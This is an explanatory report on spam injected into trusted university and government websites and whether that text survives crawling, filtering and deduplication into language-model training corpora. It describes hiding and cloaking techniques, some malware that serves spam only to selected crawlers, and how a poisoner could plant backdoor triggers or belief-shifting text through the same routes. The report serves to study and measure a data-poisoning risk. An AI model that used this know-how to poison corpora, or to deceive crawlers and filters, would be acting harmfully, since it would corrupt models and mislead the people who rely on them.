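# Hidden spam on hacked reputable websites as a risk to language model training data

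## How spam is hidden on trusted sites, and how web pages become training data

Injected spam is text or links that someone places on another party's website without permission, usually to raise a third site's position in search results. It appears on the websites of universities, government agencies, news outlets and long-established companies, often where no visitor will see it. Liao, Yuan and colleagues report in *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble* that on 9 October 2015 a Google search for "pharmacy" limited to Stanford University's web addresses brought up advertisements for cheap Viagra. The affected sites all have good reputations, and search engines, data filters and readers trust the domain, the part of a web address (such as stanford.edu) that identifies the site's owner.

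Companies and research groups train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next word or word fragment in enormous collections of text. Much of that text comes from web pages that automated programs copy in bulk, as search engines do. A spammer who adds text to a university's page may therefore also be adding it to training data unintentionally. Someone who wanted to influence a model could do this deliberately.

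### Why a link from a trusted domain has value

Search engines treat a link as a vote for the page it points to. The idea goes back to Google's beginnings: Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented Google as a prototype that made heavy use of the web's link structure. Its best-known ranking method, PageRank, gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. In its simplest form, a page shares out its own score equally among the pages it links to:

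PR(j) = Σ PR(i) / L(i)

Here PR(j) is the score of page j, the sum runs over every page i that links to j, and L(i) is the number of links on page i. If a university page has a score of 12 and three outgoing links, each link passes on 4. If an obscure blog page has a score of 1 and ten links, each passes on 0.1, so a spammer would need forty such blog links to match one from the university. Each spam link added to a hacked page also reduces the score that the page's own links pass on.

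PageRank has changed a good deal since then, but Google still lists it among its core ranking systems. Google also runs systems that look for link spam and can stop suspicious links from counting towards rankings. The security company Kaspersky thinks these defences severely limit the effect of hidden links, and that spammers profit mainly before a search engine notices them. It adds that administrators of popular sites tend to protect them well, which pushes attackers towards smaller, less protected sites. A neglected department page or a small town's website is more likely to host hidden links than a national newspaper's front page.

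Besides placing links on a trusted domain, a spammer can put a whole page there and let it rank in search results in its own right. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, so a casino advertisement on a government domain starts with an advantage it would not have elsewhere. According to the security firm UpGuard, the networks behind many such pages collect visitors from search results, sort them by location, device and interest, and send them to whichever scam or malware download pays best.

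### What injected spam looks like, and when it takes a break-in

The hidden block is the form that matters most for training data, because it sits inside a page that is otherwise genuine. Kaspersky came across such blocks through an oddity in its own products. Its software sorts websites by subject so that customers can block whole categories, and it was filing sites such as a law firm's or an online florist's under "Adult content". The pages looked innocent in a browser. Their HTML, the source code from which the browser draws the page, contained something like this:

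```html
<p>The library is open from 9 am to 5 pm.</p>
<div style="display: none;">
  garden chairs cheap
  <a href="https://example.com/">garden chairs online</a>
  buy chairs
</div>
```

A visitor sees only the opening hours. The setting `display: none` keeps the block off the screen, but the words and the link remain in the source, where any program that reads the HTML will find them. Other blocks in Kaspersky's collection have zero height and width, sit thousands of pixels beyond the edge of the screen, or use transparent text. They mostly advertise pornography and online casinos, using strings of search terms that often mix several languages. In one example, all the blocks are at the very end of the page.

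A spam block is recognizable by hidden text combined with outbound links on a subject unrelated to the site. Hidden text alone is weak evidence of spam, because Google's rules allow several ordinary uses of it, including tabs, folding menus, slideshows, tooltips, and descriptions for blind visitors who use screen readers.

A hidden block usually means that an attacker broke into the site by guessing or stealing an administrator's password, using a known flaw in outdated site software, or getting in through the hosting company. But Kaspersky also points to cases with no intruder, where the owner installed a pirated design template that already contained the links or hired a dishonest developer who added them.

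Intruders can also add new pages and leave the existing ones alone. The owner may then notice nothing, since the pages linked from the site's menus look the same as before. Liao and colleagues found more than a thousand such pages under the California state government's domain, all pointing to the same online casino. About 80% of the cases in their research involved direct intrusion. In the rest, spammers had posted through features that didn't check user submissions, such as comment sections and forums. The 80% figure is about a decade old, though, and several forms of hidden spam that researchers have described since then need no intrusion.

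Spammers can place their content on trusted sites by uploading PDF files. Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, collected these files for 17 months. A typical file has a bait image on its first page that links to a scam or a malware download, and 13 to 30 links on later pages to other such PDFs, so that the files raise each other's search rankings. Spammers upload some of the files through vulnerable software and others through services that give storage or web addresses to anyone who signs up. For this reason, Stivala and colleagues prefer to call the hosts "abused" and use "compromised" only for sites whose software an attacker has exploited.

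It can be hard to tell from outside whether spammers hacked a site or misused a feature open to the public. KCUR's *Kansas attorney general site hosts illicit content in apparent national scam campaign* (2025) describes PDFs with titles such as "DeepNude AI" that sat for several days under the attorney general's own web address, and similar files on dozens of other government sites. At one affected agency, an air-quality district in California, the webmaster traced the files to the online complaint form. Granicus, the contractor that runs web services for that agency and thousands of other public bodies, said that there had been no security breach and that someone had "abused" public-facing services. SC Media's *AI-generated porn pushed via hijacked State.gov sites* appears to describe the same wave. It uses the word "hijacked" but also relays a security researcher's view that nobody had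 exploited the sites. The complaint form suggests that "abused" is the better word. Google uses the term "user-generated spam" for spam that arrives through a channel the site's owner opened to users.

Spammers can also use a trusted site's own search page to display spam without hacking the site. When a search finds nothing, some websites return a page that repeats the query in its title, text and web address. *Into the Dark* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how spammers write an advertisement as a search query and post the resulting address on other websites, where search engine crawlers find it. The search engine then lists a page on, for example, Washington State University's domain that advertises a pornographic site. The spammer has not changed any files on the university's server, and the server creates the page only when something requests it, so an owner who inspects the site's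 files will find nothing wrong.

The last form is the forgotten subdomain. A university sets up an address such as conference.example.edu for an event and points it to rented space at a cloud provider. Later someone cancels the rental but leaves the address record in place. If the provider lets another customer claim the abandoned name, that customer controls what appears under the university's domain, again without breaking into anything the university runs. Someone can similarly take over a whole domain when its registration lapses. Google gives the example of casino content on a former elementary school's site.

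### How a web page becomes training data

Most open collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a California nonprofit that has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. Some of the largest companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, also run their own crawlers, but outsiders know much less about them.

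Common Crawl copies only part of the web. As of 2023, it published a new crawl about once a month, each with three to five billion addresses chosen largely by a score called harmonic centrality. A domain's score is the sum of what it gets from every other domain that leads to it through a chain of links. Each of those domains adds 1 divided by the number of steps in the shortest chain, so a domain that links directly adds 1 and one that is two steps away adds a half. Common Crawl includes domains with high scores first and copies more of their pages.

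Common Crawl's staff chose this measure because they consider it better than the alternatives at avoiding spam, and it may well be better at avoiding sites that consist of spam. But injected spam sits on domains that earned their links legitimately. The standing that makes a university's site attractive to spammers also leads Common Crawl to archive more of its pages. Baack reports that the staff also intervene manually against spam, but they do so to keep the crawler from getting stuck in large webs of connected junk pages, a problem that a single block of spam on a library page doesn't cause.

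Reputation does not guarantee inclusion, however. The New York Times and Facebook, for instance, block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages.

Nobody trains a model on the raw archive. Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, lists the usual means of cutting it down: selection by language, keyword lists and simple rules, classifiers, and the removal of duplicates. The order varies from project to project, but the library page with the garden chairs would typically pass through these steps:

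1. Crawl. A program requests the page and stores the HTML that the server returns. This may differ from what a person would see, because some hacked sites serve crawlers a separate version (a practice called cloaking) and some blocks appear only after a script has run.
2. Text extraction. Software turns the HTML into plain text and tries to discard menus, scripts and other boilerplate. Common Crawl usually does not keep the separate style files that can determine which parts of a page are visible.
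3. Language identification. A small program guesses the language of the text, and the builders keep the languages they want, often only English.
4. Domain filter. A rule keeps, drops or weights the page by its web address, using a blocklist, an allow-list or a reputation score. A university's address does well here regardless of what the page contains.
5. Heuristic rules. Simple tests remove text that looks like junk. One common rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark, and another drops any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities.
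6. Quality classifier. A small model scores the text by its resemblance to a collection that the builders consider good, such as Wikipedia, and drops it if the score falls below a threshold.
7. Deduplication. Software removes pages or passages that are identical or nearly so, which can catch spam that a campaign has pasted across many sites.
8. Training. The builders mix the surviving text with other sources, such as books and scientific papers, and the model learns to predict it piece by piece.

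Dataset builders often combine the latest crawl with crawls from years earlier, so hidden spam that a webmaster deleted long ago can still enter a new dataset from an old copy.

### Ordinary spam, planted text and the questions that decide the risk

Spammers write for search ranking algorithms. They rely on the link to raise the linked site's ranking, so the words around it only have to contain popular search terms. Those words may also end up in a language model's training data, but spammers have no particular reason to want that.

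A poisoning payload is text that someone plants in training data to change how the trained model behaves. It may aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Or it may aim at belief manipulation, where the model comes to favour some claim, brand or narrative without a trigger. The text could be a few fluent paragraphs about a product, without the links or strings of keywords that most obviously identify spam to people and filters.

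A spammer can also learn sooner than a poisoner whether an attempt worked. Echoed search pages can reach the first page of search results within two hours, according to Zhang and colleagues. A poisoner has to get text through every step from crawl to training, then wait for someone to release the model, with little means of checking progress along the way.

Some manipulation of AI systems avoids this wait. An AI system that looks up web pages while it writes an answer can pick up planted text even if that text never enters a training corpus. In April 2025, Google defined search spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate rankings. It has since added attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results.

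The risk to the training corpus depends on how many pages on trusted sites carry injected text, whether the crawler receives that text or only the clean version of the page, whether extraction and filtering keep it, and whether what remains is enough to change a model's behavior. The second and third factors together determine the inclusion rate, the probability that text placed on a web page ends up in the finished corpus.

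## How many reputable sites carry injected spam

Researchers have counted injected spam only on particular groups of sites, such as the world's university and government domains, the websites of one country, or the sites that one security firm monitors, and never across the whole web. Studies differ on what makes a site "affected", so their percentages are hard to compare. The broadest count of university and government sites dates from 2015, and later work is narrower in scope.

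### The 2015 count of university and government domains

Liao and colleagues searched trusted sites for words that didn't fit the sites' subjects. The search covered 403 sponsored top-level domains, which are web address endings reserved for a particular community, such as .edu for American universities and gov.cn for the Chinese government. A site with one of these endings has a fairly predictable subject, so text about slot machines stands out more than it would on an ordinary .com site.

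Their software built a profile of each domain ending from Wikipedia and search results. For .edu, the profile included "education" and "student". It then took 30 terms that spammers often use, such as "casino", and kept those whose meanings were furthest from the profile. It compared meanings using word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts.

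Next, the software searched Google and Bing for each remaining term within each ending, for example "casino" on .edu sites. A hit alone proves little, since a university may have good reasons to mention casinos. So the software ran two more searches on each site it found, one for the site together with the suspicious term and one for the site alone. It counted the words in the top ten results of each search and calculated how far apart the two sets of counts were:

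distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Here A and B are the two lists of word counts. A · B is the sum of the products of matching counts, and |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in A. The distance is 0 if both searches return the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common.

Liao and colleagues classed a site as infected if the distance was above 0.9. Spring Arbor University's student portal scored 0.97 because its casino results were near-identical advertisements whose words hardly appeared elsewhere on the site. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which teaches casino management, scored 0.14. Its casino pages are about classes and courses, much as its other pages are.

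The software also collected new spam terms from each infected site it found. After 20 rounds, the list had grown from 30 terms to 597, including "cheap essay" and "payday loan".

The searches returned about 100,000 hostnames between August and October 2015. A hostname is the full address of one site, such as library.example.edu, and a university's domain can contain hundreds of them. The software flagged 11,473 hostnames as infected, which together held about a million spam pages. Liao and colleagues used blacklists and manual checks to estimate a false detection rate of 1.5%, which means about 170 of the flagged hostnames were clean. In a separate sample of 500 pages of search results, the software caught 53 infections and missed 5.

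The 100,000 hostnames came from searches for spam terms, so they were far more likely to contain spam than hostnames picked at random. Dividing 11,473 by 100,000 gives 11%, which therefore overstates the share of trusted sites that were infected. Liao and colleagues instead compared the number of infected domains with an estimate of all the domains under each ending. The table shows both calculations for three of the endings.

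| Ending | Estimated domains | Domains examined | Infected domains | Share of all domains | Share of examined domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .edu | 8,955 | 2,502 | 246 | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| .gov | 6,251 | 1,562 | 175 | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| gov.cn | 62,667 | 2,904 | 1,240 | 2.0% | 42.7% |

The paper's main figures, about 3% for .edu and .gov and about 2% for gov.cn, are shares of all domains under those endings, so they assume that every domain that never came up in a search was clean. This assumption is weakest for gov.cn, where the searches reached fewer than 5% of the domains and found spam on more than two-fifths of those. The paper also gives 12% as the infected portion of gov.cn, but that number matches gov.cn's share of all the infected domains in the study (1,240 of 9,734), not the share of gov.cn domains that were infected.

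These counts include forum and search-page spam as well as break-ins. In a sample of 100 pages from across the whole study, 80% were direct intrusions. If that share also holds for .edu, attackers had broken into roughly 2.2% of .edu domains. How the spam got there matters less for training data than for a site's security staff, since a crawler can copy the text either way.

The method probably undercounts hidden blocks. It relies on spammers posting similar text on many pages of the same site, so it could easily miss a single block at the bottom of one library page. But a crawler that visited on a single day would have found fewer infected sites than the searches did over three months. Liao and colleagues revisited 20,000 infected pages every two days and found that most infections lasted 10 to 20 days.

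### Later counts of narrower groups

No later study seems to have repeated this search over the same range of domains. The closest is a 2021 paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues, *Scalable Detection of Promotional Website Defacements in Black Hat SEO Campaigns*, which describes a five-month trial of a monitoring service that scanned more than 38 million pages on over 7,000 commercial Chinese websites. The service found injected promotional content on 11% of the sites. About one in nine of its alarms was false.

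This trial improved on the 2015 study because the software checked the pages themselves, especially titles and other tags that visitors tend to overlook. But most of the researchers worked for Sangfor, the security company that ran the service, and the sites in its trial were not a random sample. The rate could be too high if some owners wanted monitoring because they had been hacked before, or too low if owners who want monitoring may also take better care of their sites than most.

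Companies that repair hacked websites can report what share of the sites they cleaned contained search spam, but all of those sites had already been hacked. The figure therefore can't show how many sites get hacked, though it helps show what hackers do after they get in. It probably also leaves out a lot of hidden spam, since owners who never see the spam have no reason to call for help.

A more recent count from Indonesia focuses on universities and government agencies. In *Just Dork and Crawl*, Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda (2025) looked for gambling spam on sites with Indonesian addresses from 27 May to 25 June 2025. ("Dorking" is slang for finding vulnerable or altered pages with specialized search queries.) A monitoring tool searched Google every two hours for nine words common in gambling spam, including "slot", "judi" and "bet". A crawler then visited each result and counted the gambling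 words on the page. The researchers dismissed pages with just one keyword as false alarms, and took gambling words in a page's title or address as strong evidence of an attack.

The searches produced 453 candidate pages. Of these, 15 failed to load and about 20% were false alarms, many of them because a search for "bet" also matches "between" and "beta". That left 346 confirmed pages on 147 websites:

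- Academic sites (.ac.id) had 117 of the pages, on 65 sites.
- Government sites (.go.id) had 115 pages, on 39 sites.
- Company sites (.co.id) had 46 pages.
- Sites with other Indonesian endings had the remaining 68.

About 70% of the affected sites were academic or governmental. This count also includes spam that the 2015 method could easily miss, since just over half of the pages hid content with `display: none`.

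But Zagi and colleagues did not count how many Indonesian sites were clean, so the 147 sites can't be converted into a rate. The number is better treated as a minimum for one type of spam in one month. They also cite an earlier observation of more than 2,500 hacked sites in four months, about four times their own monthly count.

### Counts of spam that needs no break-in

Spammers who abuse a site's search page leave nothing on its server, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the spam in the records of Baidu, China's largest search engine. They used 125 days of data from between 1 May and 19 September 2023, averaging 60 million addresses a day. Their software first picked out pages that looked like the lists of search links spammers post for crawlers. A language model then classified each query as an advertisement or not, based on its wording. The researchers found 3,222,864 spam addresses on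 10,209 websites, including 228 education sites and 162 government sites. They checked 1,400 of the software's decisions by hand and found rates of about 2% for both false positives and false negatives.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested thousands of well-known domains to see whether their search pages would repeat a query in the way spammers need. About 25% of education domains and 14% of government domains did. These larger percentages are easy to misquote because they count sites that spammers could abuse, whether or not they had done so. The test found the weakness on 5,230 education domains, while the Baidu data showed actual spam on 228 education sites. However, Baidu mainly serves Chinese users, so its records may miss abuse aimed at people elsewhere.

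*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) counted hijacked forgotten subdomains out of a known total of addresses that pointed to rented cloud services. The study began in 2020 with 1.5 million addresses belonging to governments, universities, large companies and other popular sites, and the list grew to 3.1 million over three years. Every week the researchers saved each site's front page and its site map, the file that lists a site's pages for search engines, and looked for groups of sites that had changed in similar ways.

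The researchers found 20,904 takeovers, equal to about 0.7% of the final list. Around 75% of the abuse was search spam. On many of the sites, the front page displayed only a maintenance notice, while thousands of other pages sat behind it. Such takeovers are still happening. The Hacker News (2025) described a group called Hazy Hawk that seizes abandoned cloud addresses in the same way.

Stivala and colleagues tracked 4.6 million links to spam PDFs on 177,835 hosts in 2022 and 2023. The host total is a poor measure of how many reputable sites were affected, because many of the hosts were free website-builder subdomains, including more than 41,000 from Weebly. Still, 204,679 of the links led to education sites, the largest subject category the researchers identified outside general hosting services. They also alerted the owners and hosting companies of affected sites. Many removed the files,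 but 97% of the notified websites later served new ones.

### Campaigns on universities, vaccines.gov and other trusted hosts

Other researchers have started from a particular spammer and looked for trusted sites that carry its links. Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘infiltrating university websites’* (2021) reported early results from a team that searched .edu sites for links to 14 prominent essay mills, companies that write students' coursework for money. The team found 117 compromised sites. A similar search of Australian education sites found 179 instances. Ridolfo, Hart-Davidson and Lindgren (2022) published their study of the practice as *'Hello is this the writing center?'*.

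Ridolfo described the early searches as small samples meant to prove that the problem existed. Some essay mills used six or more domain names, and hundreds of other domains remained to be checked. In 2015, Liao and colleagues found one essay-selling campaign on the sites of 102 American universities. Six years later, a search for only 14 companies found a similar number, which suggests that universities had not got rid of the problem.

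Not every case involved hacking. The University of Western Australia itself had posted a notice for an essay company's scholarship contest after an organization claiming to be a nonprofit approached it. A page like this shows no signs of a break-in, but a search for links will find it.

In 2025, 404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?* reported that a single spam operation had placed AI-generated articles on a subdomain of vaccines.gov, a US government site, and on sites belonging to Stanford, NPR, the American Council on Education and Nvidia. The Nvidia subdomain, apparently left over from old events, held more than 62,000 articles. The operation used the same legal notices everywhere, so searching for a sentence from one of them revealed many more domains, though 404 Media gave no total.

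These articles differ from the spam in the older counts. Some were pornographic, including some on the vaccines.gov subdomain. But many consisted of ordinary sentences about restaurants, eyelash salons or simple math problems, which a search for words like "casino" and "viagra" would miss. If spammers are moving towards this kind of text, repeating the 2015 method would find a smaller share of the spam than it did then, even if the true amount had grown.

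Stanford was among the infected universities in 2015 and among the hosts of the AI-generated articles in 2025. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford subdomains targeted by black-hat SEO attacks* (2026) reported that several of the university's pages had been redirecting visitors to weight-loss supplements. The university took the pages down after the newspaper contacted it.

### Why a share of sites is not a share of pages

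All the rates so far describe sites or domains, but a training corpus consists of pages. The 246 infected .edu domains in the 2015 study had only 250 infected hostnames between them. Spammers had typically reached one department's site and left the rest of the university alone. The choice of unit matters even more for forgotten subdomains. Frieß and colleagues found takeovers at 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, but only 0.7% of the addresses they monitored were affected.

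The number of spam pages per site varies even more. In *deSEO*, John, Yu and colleagues analyze an extreme example, a campaign that began in August 2010. Attackers broke into just over 5,000 servers, apparently through an outdated program for running online shops, and installed a script that built a fake page for each of thousands of popular search phrases. In about ten weeks, the campaign had nearly 37 million pages.

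| Count | Affected sites or hosts | Spam pages or files | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagi and colleagues, Indonesia, 2025 | 147 | 346 | 2.4 |
| Stivala and colleagues, PDFs, 2022–2023 | 177,835 | 4,648,939 | 26 |
| Liao and colleagues, .gov, 2015 | 178 | 15,720 | 88 |
| Liao and colleagues, .edu, 2015 | 250 | 29,580 | 118 |
| Zhang and colleagues, search pages, 2023 | 10,209 | 3,222,864 | 316 |
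| John and colleagues, one campaign, 2010 | about 5,000 | about 37 million | about 7,400 |

Part of the variation comes from the methods. The Indonesian researchers counted only pages that their monitoring tool had listed, and they may have missed others on the same sites. Sites within each study also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In Indonesia the median site had one affected page and the worst had 33. In the Baidu data, the website of the UN's refugee agency alone accounted for 154,969 spam addresses. The share of affected pages is hard to calculate for search pages, because a spammer can create an address for every possible query and the site then has no fixed number of pages to divide by.

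Suppose 1,000 university sites have 10,000 genuine pages each, and 30 of the sites (3%) carry injected spam.

- If each of the 30 has one altered page, spam affects 30 pages out of 10 million, or 0.0003%.
- If each has 118 added pages, the .edu average from 2015, the share is about 0.035%.
- If one of them has 62,000 added articles, like the Nvidia subdomain, and the others have one altered page each, the share is about 0.6%.
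- If the spam sits in a footer that appears on every page of the 30 sites, the share is 3%.
- If all 30 have 62,000 added articles, the share is about 16%.

The site rate is 3% in every case, but the page rate varies by a factor of about 50,000. The page rate can exceed the site rate because spammers can add more pages to a site than its owner wrote. A few badly infected sites may therefore matter more to a corpus than hundreds of sites with a single hidden block each.

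Pages also differ in how much spam they contain. Zagi and colleagues found the word "slot" 715 times on one page of an Indonesian university's site, but a hidden block in a long news article might add only a line or two. Because of this variation, measuring how much spam a model is trained on would eventually require counting words.

### The range that the evidence supports

Only a few of these counts have a denominator that helps estimate the rate of injected spam across reputable sites. Takeovers of forgotten subdomains affected 0.7% of the monitored addresses over three years, but that covers only one way to put spam on a trusted domain. The rate for American university and government domains was about 3% in 2015, but the method used probably missed many hidden blocks. The 11% rate for Chinese commercial sites comes from a more thorough scan, but the group scanned was less representative.

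A reasonable estimate is that 1 to 10% of reputable sites carry injected spam at some point during a period of several months. The share on any given day is probably lower, because owners do remove spam. The figure for the longer period is more relevant to a corpus that combines crawls from many years.

Nobody knows what share of pages on trusted domains now contains injected text, though that figure would help most. Measuring it would require drawing pages at random from those domains in a recent crawl and checking each page's source code.

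## Whether a training crawler captures the hidden text

An altered page adds spam to a corpus only if a crawler stores the altered version. The spam must be in the HTML that the server sends to that particular crawler, and the crawler must fetch the page before someone cleans it. Text extraction may still remove the spam.

### Spam in the HTML and spam added by a script

A browser downloads a page's HTML and then runs any scripts that come with it, which can add or change text. A static crawler stores the HTML without running the scripts, while a rendering crawler runs them and works with the finished page.

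Common Crawl describes its main files as raw data containing the full response from each server. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, explained in the 2019 forum thread *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc* that the project archives only HTML, without the scripts, style files and images that determine how a page looks. Its crawler, CCBot, would therefore store the library page's hidden block along with the opening hours.

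A campaign from January 2025 worked differently. The security company c/side found altered pages on more than 500 websites, including those of governments and universities. According to c/side's *Industry News, Insights and Resources*, the attackers had added scripts that created hidden links once the page was open in a browser. The company's *Client-Side Attack Recap* (2025) later put the total at about 1,000 sites. On the library page, the attackers' addition would look something like this:

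```html
<p>The library is open from 9 am to 5 pm.</p>
<script src="https://example.com/links.js"></script>
```

Cyber Security News' *New JavaScript Attack Hijacking Government And University Websites* reports that the script finds its own position in the page and inserts a block of invisible links just before it. The script files had names such as "harvardpress" and "malagaadventures", which suggests that the attackers kept a separate list of links for each victim. Because the files were on the attackers' own server, they could also change the links at any time without accessing the hacked site again.

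CCBot would store the second line of the example, with the script's address, but none of the links, so a corpus built from that copy would contain no spam from the page. The same limit applies to planting text through ads. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main content of automatically placed ads doesn't appear in the text that crawlers collect, but reader comments generally do, because they are usually in the static HTML.

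Spammers have little reason to care about this difference, since Google renders pages. Screaming Frog, which makes website-checking software, says Google fetches the static HTML first and runs the scripts a median of about five seconds later. Google's John Mueller said in 2017 that a link added by a script passes on ranking value like any other, according to searchVIU's *JavaScript Crawling Study*.

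Most AI companies' crawlers seem not to run JavaScript, although the evidence is thin. In April 2026, GenBox's *Experiment* recorded which items several crawlers requested from a test page. Some of the items could be requested only by running a script. Googlebot requested those items, but OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and a Meta crawler did not. CCBot had not yet visited the page. searchVIU's *AI Crawlers & JavaScript Rendering* also reports that Google's and Microsoft's crawlers run JavaScript, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Perplexity do not.

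A training crawler that rendered pages would capture the script-added links that Common Crawl misses, but it could also work out which text a visitor would see and save only that. A static archive contains less script-added spam, but corpus builders have fewer ways to recognize the hidden blocks it does contain.

### Which crawlers receive the spam

Some malware on hacked sites sends different content depending on who requests the page. The simplest check uses the User-Agent, a line of text in which a browser or crawler identifies itself. Googlebot's includes the word "Googlebot", and CCBot's current one is "CCBot/2.0".

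Sucuri's *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026) describes a customer's website where attackers had added code to the end of a genuine file. The code compared each visitor's User-Agent with a list of search crawlers that included Googlebot, Bingbot and Baiduspider. People using ordinary browsers got the normal site. When a listed crawler requested a page, the code sent gambling advertisements instead and stopped the real site from loading. It fetched the advertisements from the attackers' server, so the spam was never in the site's own files.

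Anyone can put "Googlebot" in a User-Agent, though, including a site owner or security researcher looking for cloaked spam. Such forgery is common. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* reports that scanners looking for passwords in August 2026 used the names of 13 AI crawlers. Some malware therefore also checks the request's network address, which is much harder to fake. Sucuri's *Malware Intercepts Googlebot via IP-Verified Conditional Logic* analyses a script that contained a long list of Google's address ranges. The script served spam only to visitors that had both the Googlebot name and a Google address. If a visitor used the name from any other address, the script sent it to the clean home page and logged a "Fake GoogleBot". Sucuri knew of only five sites infected with this version.

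Malware for Microsoft's web server software, IIS, does this on a larger scale. Elastic Security Labs' *BADIIS to the Bone* describes a campaign that infected more than 1,800 servers, about 8% of them belonging to government bodies. The malware checks whether a visitor identifies itself as Googlebot, Bing's bingbot, or the crawler of one of the South Korean search engines Naver and Daum. When one of these crawlers requests a genuine page, the malware inserts spam links near the top of the HTML. Most of the links lead to pages on the same site that don't exist. If the crawler follows one, the malware fetches a page of spam from elsewhere and returns it as if it were part of the site. A crawler with any other name gets the genuine page without the links, and an error message if it requests one of the nonexistent pages.

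Other malware has a similar focus:

- TOLLBOOTH, which Elastic Security Labs (2025) investigated with the Texas A&M University System, was set to look for "googlebot". A fallback list suggests that it had also targeted Bing and Yahoo.
- Gamshen, a program that the security company ESET found on hacked Windows servers, becomes active only for Googlebot, as Cyber Security News reports.
- Several versions of BadIIS check for the names of particular search sites, according to Trend Micro.

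The crawlers named in these analyses all belong to search engines. Malware that looks only for these crawlers would treat CCBot, GPTBot or ClaudeBot as an ordinary visitor and send it the clean page. Cloaking therefore probably keeps a good deal of search spam out of Common Crawl. If Google, Microsoft or Baidu train models on pages that their search crawlers fetched, they would not have this protection and would have to rely on their own spam detection.

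A training crawler could still receive the spam if the malware's list matched any name containing "bot", which would include CCBot. Cisco Talos' *From PDB strings to MaaS* describes a version of BadIIS that was apparently sold or shared among several criminal groups. One setting replaces a site's content for ordinary visitors as well as search crawlers, in a percentage of traffic that the operator chooses. With this setting on, a crawler that the malware didn't recognize could also receive spam.

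Attackers could also add training crawlers to their lists. TOLLBOOTH downloads its settings from the attackers' server, so they can change its targets without reinstalling it. CCBot is easy to identify because Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its name and network addresses so that site owners can spot impostors. Some AI crawlers are harder to identify. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, reported that the AI search company Perplexity kept changing its crawler's name and network. Malware that checks names would mistake such a crawler for a human visitor.

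Researchers have shown that cloaking can single out AI systems. *A Whole New World* (2025) proposes that a malicious website could recognize AI agents, programs that browse the web on a user's behalf, and send them a different page from the one people see. According to webhosting.today's *The File Nobody Watches* (2026), the security company SPLX used a one-line check of the User-Agent in October 2025 to give AI crawlers invented content, which AI systems then repeated as fact. Both concern systems that read pages while answering a request, and neither is evidence that anyone has used a hacked university or government site to send different content to a training crawler.

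Cloaking also affects how well the counts of infected sites apply to training data. The 2015 study of university and government domains relied on Google and Bing results, so its 3% rate includes spam that only search crawlers received. The Indonesian count is a better guide because it included only sites where the researchers' own crawler also found the gambling words, so it would have left out spam shown only to Google.

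Spam hidden with `display: none` is more likely to reach Common Crawl than cloaked spam, which the server sends only to selected crawlers such as Googlebot. An attacker who cloaks spam doesn't need to hide it, because visitors never receive it. `display: none` is useful when the server sends everyone the same HTML, including Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot.

### Whether the spam is online when the crawler calls

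Common Crawl visits a page occasionally at most, so the owner may remove the spam before a visit. The most detailed timings come from the Indonesian study, in which Zagi and colleagues rechecked the altered pages every hour for up to a month and recorded when the gambling words disappeared. The words disappeared at least once from 279 of the 346 pages, and the first disappearance came after a mean of 74.7 hours and a median of 32.7. About 43% of these pages were clean within a day, but 13.3% took more than a week.

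These times probably understate how long the spam was online, because measurement started only when the monitoring tool found the page through Google, and attackers may have altered the page days earlier. A disappearance didn't always mean a repair, since the researchers also counted times when their crawler couldn't reach the page. On one page the gambling words vanished and returned 112 times, or about once every six hours, and an administrator is unlikely to have fixed it that often. Whether a page is repaired or offline, a training crawler can't copy spam from it.

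Suppose a page carries spam for 75 hours and a crawler visits once, at a random moment in a 30-day period. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so the chance that the crawler captures the spam is:

75 / 720 ≈ 10%

The same calculation gives very different results for other pages:

| What happens during the 30 days | Hours with spam | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| The owner removes the spam after the median time | 32.7 | 4.5% |
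| The owner removes it after about the mean time | 75 | 10% |
| The owner takes a week | 168 | 23% |
| Attackers alter the page three times, for 75 hours each | 225 | 31% |
| Nobody removes the spam | 720 | 100% |

On 150 of the 346 Indonesian pages, the gambling content disappeared and later came back. Malware often causes this by reinstalling itself. Cisco Talos found that one BadIIS installer keeps a hidden second copy and restores the malware whenever the server restarts. Monarx's *High-Persistence WordPress SEO Spam Toolkit Bundle 149* describes a program that adds invisible gambling spam to pages and stores nine backup copies of itself, any of which can restore the whole infection. The spam may therefore return if an owner deletes only the file that produces it. *Fix the cloaked keywords and links hack*, a repair guide on Google's web.dev site, tells owners to keep looking for malicious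 files after removing the first ones they find.

Neglected pages raise the average even more. The remaining 67 Indonesian pages were never clean during the study. On 55 of them the number of gambling words changed occasionally, so someone was still editing the spam. On the other 12 it stayed constant. If these 67 pages carried spam for 30 days and the other 279 carried it once for 74.7 hours, a crawler visiting every page once in that period would capture spam on about 96 of the 346, or 28%. The 67 neglected pages would account for about 70% of those captures. Counting the repeat attacks would raise the total.

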